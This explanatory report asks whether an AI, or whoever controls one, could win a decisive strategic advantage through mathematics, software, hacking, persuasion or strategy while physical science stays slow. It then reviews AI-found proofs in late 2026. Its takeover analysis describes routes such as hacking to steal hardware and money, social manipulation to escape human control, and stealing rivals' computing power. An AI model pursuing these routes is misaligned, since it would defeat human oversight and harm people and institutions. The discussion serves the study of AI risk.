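# Could a decisive advantage be won without new scientific instruments? Mathematics, software, hacking, persuasion and strategy

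## What fields without new instruments have in common

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals and dictate what follows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 in *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen once machines become smarter than people. The holder could be an AI system acting for itself, or a company or government that controls one. People who worry about such a lead often imagine it coming from new physical technology, such as nanotechnology or an unfamiliar weapon. Such technology usually requires laboratories, factories and years of work.

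Mathematics, software, hacking, persuasion and strategy can advance without new scientific instruments. A mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, and a programmer can try an idea in seconds on an existing computer. If advanced AI greatly sped up these five fields while physics, chemistry and biology kept roughly their present pace, could somebody still win a decisive strategic advantage? The answer depends partly on what the five fields have in common, which is less than it first appears.

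### Instrument-paced science

Instrument-paced science is research that can go no faster than people can build and run physical apparatus. Particle physics is the clearest example. Its main instrument is the collider, which smashes particles together so that physicists can study what comes out. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva. Physicists made the case for the LHC in 1984. According to CERN's *FCC Study media kit*, approval took some ten years, and the magnets took 25 years to develop and install. The LHC began operation in 2009 (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). Physicists used it to confirm that the Higgs boson exists in 2012, 28 years after they first argued for building it.

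Its proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider, would be no quicker. It would be a 91-kilometre ring at an average depth of 200 metres and would cost 15 billion Swiss francs over 12 years. In May 2026, CERN (2026) named it the preferred next project, with a decision due by 2028. The media kit gives a start date in the mid-2040s, but the timeline in CERN's *Future Circular Collider* gives the late 2040s, after an installation phase from 2038 to 2046.

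Would greater intelligence help? Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, doubts that it would help much here. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and expects a great deal from AI elsewhere, but notes that particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories and too little collider data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might do little better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. (The writer Kevin Kelly has a name, "thinkism", for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems.)

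Engineering accounts for only part of the delay in that exception. The US Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993, after construction had begun. Canelli writes that the LHC met the same kind of resistance and that CERN cut roughly 800 permanent staff to absorb the cost. Getting approval took about ten of the 25 years between the first case for the LHC and its start. An AI that was very good at persuading governments might save some of those years, though somebody would still have to dig the tunnel and wind the magnets. Amodei also expects such limits to loosen over time, as AI finds new experimental methods and ways around old obstacles. The assumption that physical science keeps its current pace is therefore safest over a few years and gets weaker over decades.

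### What would count as decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient to let a project "achieve complete world domination". A project might not use that advantage, but if it did, it could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, stresses that whether a project gains such an advantage depends on the gap between it and the next one. In Bostrom's historical examples, that gap was a few months to a few years. If the leader can test an idea in ten seconds, so can a rival, so fast trials widen the gap only if the leader has better ideas or many more machines to test them on.

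Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the contrary in a passage that KatjaGrace printed beside the summary. He said that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the lead is enormous. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. (That comes to ten trillion dollars' worth of work, still a modest fraction of world output.) A commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that nobody has to out-produce the whole world. It might be enough to have a lead over a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or to be able to steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano replied that stealing works only for a group that is better at it than everyone else, and that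 AI looked more suited to production than to war.

The objection is fair, and it explains why hacking and persuasion belong in the discussion, because both are ways of getting control of things other people have built. Whether they can do so on the necessary scale is an empirical question, and Christiano's arithmetic does not settle it.

"World domination" is hard to test for. The blogger pimpale offers a stricter test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the "plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, while continuing to develop its own. Under this test, rivals might keep their governments but would have no prospect of catching up.

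The clause about will affects which cases count as a decisive advantage. For some years after 1945 only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers favoured a preventive war. President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. Under Bostrom's definition, it is debatable whether the United States had the advantage and declined to use it (some of the reading group doubted that a few bombs would have beaten the Soviet Union in any case). Under pimpale's, an option that a government would never take gives that government no advantage, though it might give one to a terrorist group. Peaceful routes can also pass the test. An enforceable treaty that put all advanced AI work into one international project would give the advantage to whoever jointly led the project.

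Doing enormous damage is not enough under either definition. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, since the holder may also have to be safe from any present or future attack. An attacker that blacks out a rival's cities and then loses its own to nuclear retaliation has not gained a decisive advantage.

### No new instrument does not mean no apparatus

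Of the five fields, only mathematics comes close to pure thought. A proof is right or wrong whatever the world is like, so no experiment is necessary, and a computer can check the proof if the mathematician writes it in a suitable language.

Programmers can write software on ordinary computers that already exist, and test it by running it. AI research fits this pattern less well, because an experiment may occupy thousands of specialised chips for days. In that case, an AI company's research compute is scientific equipment in much the same sense as a telescope.

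pimpale contrasts nuclear weapons, which take enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons, which take a wet laboratory, with cyberweapons, which take "only a computer". That is true of writing the weapon. To know that it works, the hacker also needs the target or a good copy of it. For a popular web browser the copy is a free download. The control system of a particular power station, with its own old equipment and odd settings, is much harder to copy, and practising on the real one risks alerting the people who run it.

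Persuasion has to be tested on real people, because a persuader can rehearse against a simulated listener but can't learn from it whether a person would actually change their mind. People also read and type at their own speed. Amodei lists "anything involving communicating with people" among the things whose pace intelligence may not be able to change, along with cells, hardware and even existing software infrastructure.

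Strategists can often test a strategy for real only once. A general staff can play a hundred war games and a company can model a takeover in detail, but neither can repeat the actual war or takeover under the same conditions. Strategists need a good substitute for the event more than they need an instrument, and it is difficult to know in advance how good a substitute is.

### How many trials fit into thirty days

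Trial time, which is how long it takes to try one idea and learn whether it worked, varies widely. Running a program against a test might take ten seconds, and an AI training experiment might take a week; both figures are assumptions, chosen because they are round. For persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time. In the first of its four experiments, people discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human who was trying to change their view, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

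| One trial | Time it takes | Trials in 30 days, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program against a test | 10 seconds (assumed) | about 259,000 |
| One persuasive conversation | 14 minutes (median in Hackenburg and colleagues) | about 3,000 |
| One AI training experiment | 1 week (assumed) | 4 |
| Building a new collider | a decade or more | 0 |

Running trials in parallel increases the total number of trials but not the number of successive rounds. The four experiments together comprised 18,978 conversations, which at 14 minutes each would have taken about 184 days end to end. With a thousand people chatting at once, a persuader could hold three million conversations in the month. But if each attempt has to build on the result of the one before, there is still time for only about 3,000 rounds, however many people take part in each. Similarly, ten more laboratories would let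 an AI company run ten more training experiments a week, but it could still complete only four in the month if each depended on the last. Parallel work would not help with the collider, since ten colliders begun today would all be unfinished in thirty days.

The persuasion row also makes persuasion look quicker to test than it is. A program usually passes or fails a test, so one run is enough. But people differ so much that one conversation reveals almost nothing about whether a new way of arguing is better than the old one. In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 1,030 conversations with elite competitive debaters and found that the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1. That suggests it takes at least a thousand conversations to measure a difference to within 1.5 points. Held one at a time,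 those would take nearly ten days, so a month would be enough to test three ideas, not three thousand. Held all at once, they would take 14 minutes, plus the time needed to find a thousand willing people. How fast a persuader learns may therefore depend more on access to an audience than on cleverness. A company whose chatbot already talks to millions of people has that access, unlike a newcomer.

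### Trial time, transfer and power

The first question to ask about any of these fields is how long a trial takes, and the second is whether the result transfers, meaning whether success in the test carries over to the real target. The second question hardly arises in mathematics, where a correct proof is itself the goal, but it does in all the other fields. A program can pass its tests and fail on the first unusual input from a customer, and a hacker who gets through a practice network may never have faced an alert defender. pimpale reports a similar worry about new weapons, which may not work as intended outside tests or may not fit into the armed forces that are supposed to use them.

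Researchers can partly test transfer directly. Most of the evidence in Hackenburg and colleagues comes from people rating their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, which costs them nothing. Their last experiment measured real donations to the charity Save the Children instead, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them. Donating is an action rather than an opinion, but persuading someone to donate is still far from persuading an official to hand over a password or a cabinet to surrender.

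Trials are often fast because they use a stand-in for the real target, such as a copied server, a simulated voter or a war game with fixed rules. The more the stand-in leaves out, the faster the trials tend to run and the less well their results transfer to the real target. A field's fast trials can therefore be a reason to doubt its results.

The last factor is power, meaning whether success in the field gives its holder control over anything outside it. Computers have played chess better than any human for decades without giving their owners political power. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more generally, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from any effect on society, with many points at which people and institutions can intervene. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it cannot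 remove them by improving its own design.

The argument is strongest when an effect depends on other people's cooperation, such as a hospital adopting a new tool and a regulator allowing it. It is weaker for hacking, because the intruder needs nobody's permission and the victim's own machines carry out the instructions. It is weakest for mathematics. Most theorems give their discoverers no power over anyone, but one that led to a practical way of breaking a widely used cipher would expose the messages of everyone who relied on it.

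## The dispute over whether thinking alone is enough

Nobody has yet used AI to win a decisive advantage, so much of the case for and against the possibility rests on argument. The argument in favour has four premises:

1. Some fields give quick feedback, so an AI can try many ideas in them without waiting for new apparatus.
2. Better thinking wins in those fields.
3. Winning there gives control of people, money and existing machines.
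4. Rivals cannot catch up or retaliate in time.

All four premises have to hold. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and thought them independent, should give the conclusion only 41%. But the premises are linked, since an AI far ahead at hacking could use that skill to slow its rivals down. Different fields can also satisfy different premises. For example, a mathematical discovery might break a cipher, which a hacker might then exploit to take over machines. Most critics accept some of the premises, so it helps to know which one each critic disputes.

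### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom is the best-known defender of the last three premises. *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The first two columns below follow *Superintelligence 8*, another chapter summary from the 2014 reading group. The last column gives the main thing an AI would have to wait for when using each superpower, and is not Bostrom's.

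| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | What it would wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter | Research compute |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Events and opponents' moves |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support | People's replies and decisions |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Access to the target |
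| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories, prototypes and factories |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over | Customers, suppliers and sometimes factories |

Delays in developing new instruments would slow technology research the most. An AI might design a better missile in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to build it, test it in flight and find its faults. Surveillance is a partial exception, because the cameras and phones already exist. If physical science keeps its present pace, the AI loses its most obvious route to new weapons and has to obtain existing ones.

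An AI might use one superpower to gain another. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that it could make a lot of money through hacking or economic productivity, then use that money and ordinary social skill to get human researchers to help.

Bostrom counts a skill as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In hacking, an AI would have to beat all other hackers and defenders put together, including those with AI of their own, and not just the world's best hacker. An AI that met this standard would satisfy the second premise almost by definition, so the dispute is then about whether anyone could get that far ahead.

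### Kelly's objection and a reply

Kelly attacks the first premise in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, which argues against the Singularity, the idea that a smarter-than-human AI will build still smarter ones and soon solve every technical problem. He accepts that such an AI might well exist by 2045, but says "not much" would happen the day after it appeared. He thinks people who expect more are confusing intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, or get from past nuclear fission experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. Curing cancer would require experiments on living things, which take days, months or years.

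Each of these examples requires a fact about nature that nobody has measured or a machine that nobody has made to work. Mathematicians need neither, and hackers usually don't either. A hacker's target is designed by people, and its behaviour follows from code that the hacker can often get a copy of. The hacker still has to discover some facts, such as which version of a program a company runs, but a scan or a phone call may be enough.

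Kelly's own reasoning is consistent with this difference. He says that researchers must test their models in calendar time "to match the rate of their targets". His rule therefore supports quick progress in software and much of hacking, where a target such as a web browser is very fast. Progress in persuasion and strategy would be slow because their targets are people and governments, as it is in biology, where a target such as a cell is slow.

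Kelly's later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, is broader. It says that solving problems also takes data, experience, imagination and persistence, and that a scientist who keeps repeating an experiment until it works sometimes beats a cleverer one. This objection does apply to mathematics and hacking, but there is little reason to expect an AI to lack persistence, since a program does not get bored. Kelly also remarks that AI is becoming a commodity and that people will be able to buy as much of it as they can afford. This is a bigger problem for the argument, because if rivals can buy the same intelligence, the fourth premise is doubtful even where feedback is instant.

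The New Atlantis lists another of Kelly's claims, that intelligence has no single dimension and so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The four premises don't depend on that phrase, because an AI that was excellent at finding software flaws and useless at everything else would still be a formidable hacker.

A blogger replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013), partly by pointing to speed. Neurons fire about 200 times a second and computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, so a mind running on chips might think ten million times faster than a person. Speed alone does not answer Kelly, because if such a mind started an AI training experiment that took a week, it would still have to wait the week, which it would experience as about 190,000 years.

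Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, can be used to estimate how much faster thinking would speed up a project. If thinking takes up a fraction *f* of the project's time, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. With an AI that thinks 100 times as fast, a project that was half thinking and half waiting would go only about twice as fast, while one that was 99% thinking would go about 50 times as fast.

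The formula assumes that the number and length of the experiments stay the same, which *Think Twice* disputes. The blogger suggests making experiments faster, smaller and more efficient, running them in parallel, and choosing better ones. The last matters most here because it needs no new equipment. The blogger says a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. If each experiment took a week and they ran one after another, that would take ten weeks instead of about 19 years. These numbers are only illustrative, and the time saved would depend on the real ratio.

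The evidence for a large ratio is that people have often been slow to notice what they could already have known. *Think Twice* gives the example of the hot-air balloon. The ancient Egyptians had the materials to make one, but as far as anyone knows, none flew until 1783. Amodei gives a better-documented example, CRISPR, which is a component of bacterial immune systems. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, discoveries of this kind could come at least ten times as often, which would be a big gain in biology, the field Kelly argues from.

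Such cases show that good ideas can go unused for a long time. They are poor evidence of how many such ideas exist now, because they include only ideas that eventually worked, and nobody keeps a matching list of ideas that looked just as good but failed their first test. The blogger's other example is the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. But the governments involved also spent heavily on laboratories and factories, so the war is weak evidence of what thinking could do without them.

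An AI that worked out something new and correct about ageing from published papers alone would be strong evidence against Kelly's view. The nearest example so far is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and it partly supports both sides. Kelly mocked a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders some proteins by post and has nanotechnology a few days later. AlphaFold has since won its creators a Nobel Prize, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and the nanotechnology in the scenario has not followed.

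### Amodei's five limits

Amodei takes a position between Kelly and the blogger. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He compares extra intelligence to extra pilots, who add little to an air force that is short of planes. Thinking mainly of biology, he lists five things that would be in short supply once intelligence was plentiful. They affect the five fields in this report very differently.

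The speed of the outside world mainly affects how long each trial takes, so it limits persuasion and strategy most and mathematics hardly at all. Hacking falls in between, since hackers may have to wait for an employee to open an email. Amodei thinks a large project may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce, because many experiments have to follow one another.

Mathematicians also need little data, and so do programmers writing ordinary software, though companies need a great deal to train AI models. Hackers and strategists often lack secrets, such as a password or the position of a submarine, that they cannot work out by reasoning alone. But unlike an unmeasured fact of physics, a secret is already known to somebody, so it can be stolen. Successful hacking could therefore supply some of the data needed for strategy and persuasion.

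Amodei's third limit is intrinsic complexity. His example is the three-body problem, in which three objects such as stars pull on one another and a tiny error in their starting positions grows until prediction fails. Wars and markets are probably somewhat like this. Mathematics and software have a different limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. This does little to protect software from hackers, who need to find only one flaw, not a procedure for finding them all.

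The constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei is describing an aligned AI, one that shares its makers' good intentions, and he assumes it would respect these constraints. An actor trying to overcome all rivals might not, especially in hacking, which can be done without anyone's permission. But even an actor who ignored every regulator would have to persuade or replace a general who refused an order.

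Physical laws affect all five fields through the computers the AI runs on. A chip can hold only so many transistors, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Today's chips use far more than that minimum, so the number of chips that factories have made is a more pressing limit. The leader and its rivals all face this limit, though one that was good enough at hacking could steal computing power from the others.

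The limits are weakest in mathematics and strongest in persuasion and strategy. This is a problem for the four-premise argument, because mathematics also gives the least direct power over people.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, dispute the second premise. They argue that even unlimited intelligence would not help much with some tasks, because those tasks depend on predicting chaotic systems. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Detailed simulations that forecast more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess based on a place's historical averages.

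Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball that bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two is at least 5 centimetres. Two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance *d* apart, would hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points and bounce off at an angle to each other of at least 2*d*/*R*. When they reached the next disk, they would be at least 2*L*/*R* times *d* apart. Since 2*L*/*R* is at least 5, any uncertainty about the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

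After 12 bounces, *d* has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. If it began as the width of an atom, it is now 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk. One ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. Better instruments also help little before that point. A player who knew the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces, and one whose measurements were 10,000 times finer could predict about 12.

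This applies to people only in part. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that chaos in networks of neurons typically shows in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would soon stop matching the original, so a persuader could not rehearse on the copy and rely on the result. But a great deal of behaviour is not chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says that people are clearly predictable in some respects, even over long periods. Mass persuasion also depends on averages, which can be stable when individuals are not, so a campaign manager does not need to know what any particular voter will do.

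Chaos matters even less in mathematics, software and hacking. Engineers build computers to suppress small disturbances, so the same program given the same input normally does the same thing.

The blog post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made planning impossible, humans could not plan either, but they do. It adds that people can sometimes control a system they cannot predict. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration will hold it upright. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* similarly noted that people deal with the weather by preparing for whatever comes. Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp.

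The chaos objection is strong against long, exact schemes. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI's remark changes somebody's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in factories able to kill everyone. The objection is much weaker against an opponent that checks its progress every hour and adjusts its plan. Such an opponent needs only short-range predictions and benefits from thinking fast.

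The objection would be weaker if an AI could reliably predict, weeks ahead, what named individuals would decide in close cases, and if its accuracy kept rising with more computing power. AI Impacts proposed an easier check, which is to study the most effective brainwashing people have ever managed on one another to see what the limits of persuasion might be. It had not yet done this in 2023.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

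Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the second premise, but only for particular skills. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better at forecasting or persuasion than people working with AI. Narayanan explained why in an interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He said that human professionals have already reached the limit of performance in many tasks, and that no "magic piece of text" will persuade people of something they never wanted to believe.

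That may be true and still leave plenty of room for persuasion. A persuader who can talk to millions of people can look for those who are already half willing, rather than trying to convert the most stubborn. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions more than elite debaters did, which suggests that the limit on persuasion is at least somewhat above what the best humans achieve. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be.

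The comparison with people *working with AI* makes the prediction harder to refute. A team can always match its AI by accepting whatever the AI suggests, so the AI can do better only if the humans overrule it and make things worse. The comparison also makes the prediction less reassuring, because a government or company using AI is such a team, and it could hold a decisive advantage over victims who might have no comparable AI.

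The blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) tries to estimate how accurate forecasts can get. It starts from a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others, which found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. This might mean that little predictability was left to find. The blogger replies that sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain, for instance by capping salaries so that rich teams cannot buy all the best players. On questions that are mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports figures suggest is possible.

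The blogger uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, a professional forecaster 35 and a perfect one 100. Analogies with past improvements in forecasting and chess put the best possible AI at 56, 65 or 85. If skilled human bettors gave an event a 50% chance and it then happened, the AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. The blogger admits that these are guesses built on guesses, but they show that an AI could score far above human experts and still be unsure about most things.

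A small edge matters more when its holder can use it many times. A gambler with a 54% chance of winning each even-money bet gains little from that edge on a single bet, but has about a 99% chance of being ahead after a thousand independent bets. A trader or a hacker with thousands of targets may be able to use an edge that often, but a head of state deciding whether to start a war cannot.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts summarises, think that intelligence gives less of an advantage as goals become more distant. Their evidence comes from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests instead that chief executives may also need charisma, and that selecting for it may leave less room to select for intelligence. It accepts that AI's advantage over people may be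 smaller than one might expect, but doubts that the advantage is close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if AI systems working alone kept extending their lead over the best teams of people using AI, either in forecasting real events or in changing decisions that require people to give something up. AI scores that levelled off at or just above the human level would support their view.

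### From skill to power

The third premise, that winning in these fields brings control, often goes unstated. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* states a broad version of it, in which AI systems gain power and resources because they are far more intelligent than people, and then looks for gaps. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish says that Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who fear superintelligence mainly about this step from capability to power.

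Bostrom argues from human history that much greater intelligence should bring extreme power, because humans came to dominate other animals with only slightly better mental faculties. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who replies that much larger increases in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse, where the elephant has a much larger brain but does not control the mouse.

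Davis is right that brains alone did not bring power. Bostrom himself says that better mental faculties allowed humans to pass on their culture, so each generation could build on what the last had learned. But AI systems are unusually well equipped for this, because a company can copy everything one system has learned into a million others. Unlike elephants, they would also start in a world full of machines that anyone with the right password can control.

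A skill brings power only while other people follow the rules that make it valuable. One member of the reading group worried that an AI trading shares could gather a significant part of the world's wealth. Another answered that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate this, and would make people buy shares in person and sign on paper. Victims of hacking could likewise unplug some machines, though they could hardly unplug a power grid or a hospital for long. The third premise is therefore more plausible for machines people cannot do without, and for theft nobody notices until it is over.

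The fourth premise is that the leader would stay ahead long enough to use its advantage. Christiano's view that new technologies normally spread counts against this, as does Kelly's remark about buying intelligence like a commodity. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman treat the question as open in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some people expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive, giving the first mover a lasting lead. Even a lasting lead would not solve the problem of nuclear retaliation. If rivals can copy a leading AI within six months, its owner has only that long to turn the AI's skill into control.

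## Mathematics: what machine-checked proofs have changed

Two of the four premises, that feedback is quick and that better thinking wins, hold more clearly in mathematics than in any other field. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several questions that people had failed to answer for decades, including one open since 1859. The third premise, that winning brings control of people, money and machines, looks much weaker here, except where a discovery helps break a cipher.

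### How a computer checks a proof

A proof needs no experiment, but it used to be hard to be sure that a long one was correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After about four years, the referees were only 99% certain that it was correct. In 2014 Hales and a team of colleagues finished a machine-checked proof, one written so that a computer can verify every step.

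AI systems can now write such proofs themselves, usually in a language called Lean, by proposing a proof, checking it and repairing it. Suppose an AI has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. It first writes the statement in Lean, which defines an even number as twice some whole number. It then writes a proof that calls the two numbers 2*k* and 2*m* and gives their sum as 2(*k* × *m*). Lean cannot derive that step from the rules of arithmetic, so it rejects the proof and prints the equation that failed. The AI reads the message and corrects the sum to 2(*k* + *m*). Every step now follows, and Lean accepts the proof.

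A serious proof has many thousands of steps, so the AI divides it into smaller claims and proves them one at a time, using the same loop. A trial often takes seconds and needs no human judge, so an AI can make any number of mistakes and lose only computing time. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

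### The Riemann hypothesis

The biggest test of this method so far was the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as the claim that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If so, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

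On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Alpöge guided the approach, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the Mathlib statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

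Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended on Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumptions. A version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein used several AI systems to write a guide for human readers. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical language. People could be sure of the theorem within a day, long before they could follow the argument. This removes a delay for somebody racing a rival, who can safely use a result that nobody on their side understands.

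### What a theorem is worth to its holder

Anthropic probably wouldn't have gained any power by keeping the proof secret, because anyone who wanted to use the Riemann hypothesis could already assume it. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to work if a generalised form of the hypothesis was true. Encryption software has long used a randomised version of Miller's test, with a negligible chance of error. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised form too, so Miller's test is now certain to work, but the software runs just as it did before.

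An attack on a cipher that works only if the Riemann hypothesis is true would have worked just as well before the proof. The proof matters more as a sign of what else the AI might be able to find.

A new algorithm can change more than a proof of something people already believed can, because a computer can run it. How much it changes depends on the size of the improvement. In the 3SUM problem, a computer has to find out whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and many computer scientists assumed that nobody could get the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points, which takes about *n*³ steps.

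In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The running-time exponents are now 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

For a list of a billion numbers, *n*² is 10¹⁸ steps. The new method divides this by *n* to the power 0.0008, which is about 1.017, so it saves about 1.6% of the steps. This estimate ignores constants, and the saving disappears if each step of the new method takes 2% longer than a step of the old one. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For shortest routes on a network of a million points, the saving is about 0.7%.

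The result may matter more for what other researchers do next. They had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems could not have much faster algorithms either. That argument no longer works, so they have one less reason to give up looking for such algorithms, though the result doesn't provide any.

### Why a faster 3-SAT algorithm breaks nothing yet

At first sight, the most alarming result of the autumn concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem. It has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables satisfies every condition. An attacker can write the search for a cipher's secret key as a 3-SAT problem, so a fast enough algorithm would break almost every cipher in use.

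With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings. Faster methods than trying them all have existed for decades, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method takes at least 2 to the power *cn* steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) briefly explains the problem and the hypothesis. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation a day later. One of Anthropic's internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The website that hosts the paper labels it as primarily AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts".

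Both algorithms are subexponential, which means that the exponent in their running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An example is a running time of 2 to the power √*n*. With 10,000 variables, that would be 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far fewer than 2 to the power 10,000. But 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, which is still too many steps for any existing computer.

This is also why P versus NP remains open. The question is, in effect, whether 3-SAT has a polynomial algorithm, meaning one that takes at most about *n*², *n*³ or some other fixed power of *n* steps. With 10,000 variables, *n*³ is only 10¹², and 2 to the power √*n* eventually overtakes any fixed power of *n*. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point and adds that the refutation does not offer a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

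In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a problem must be before the algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility. The better of its two versions needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. The algorithm is impractical because it tries every possibility on any problem that fits in a computer's memory.

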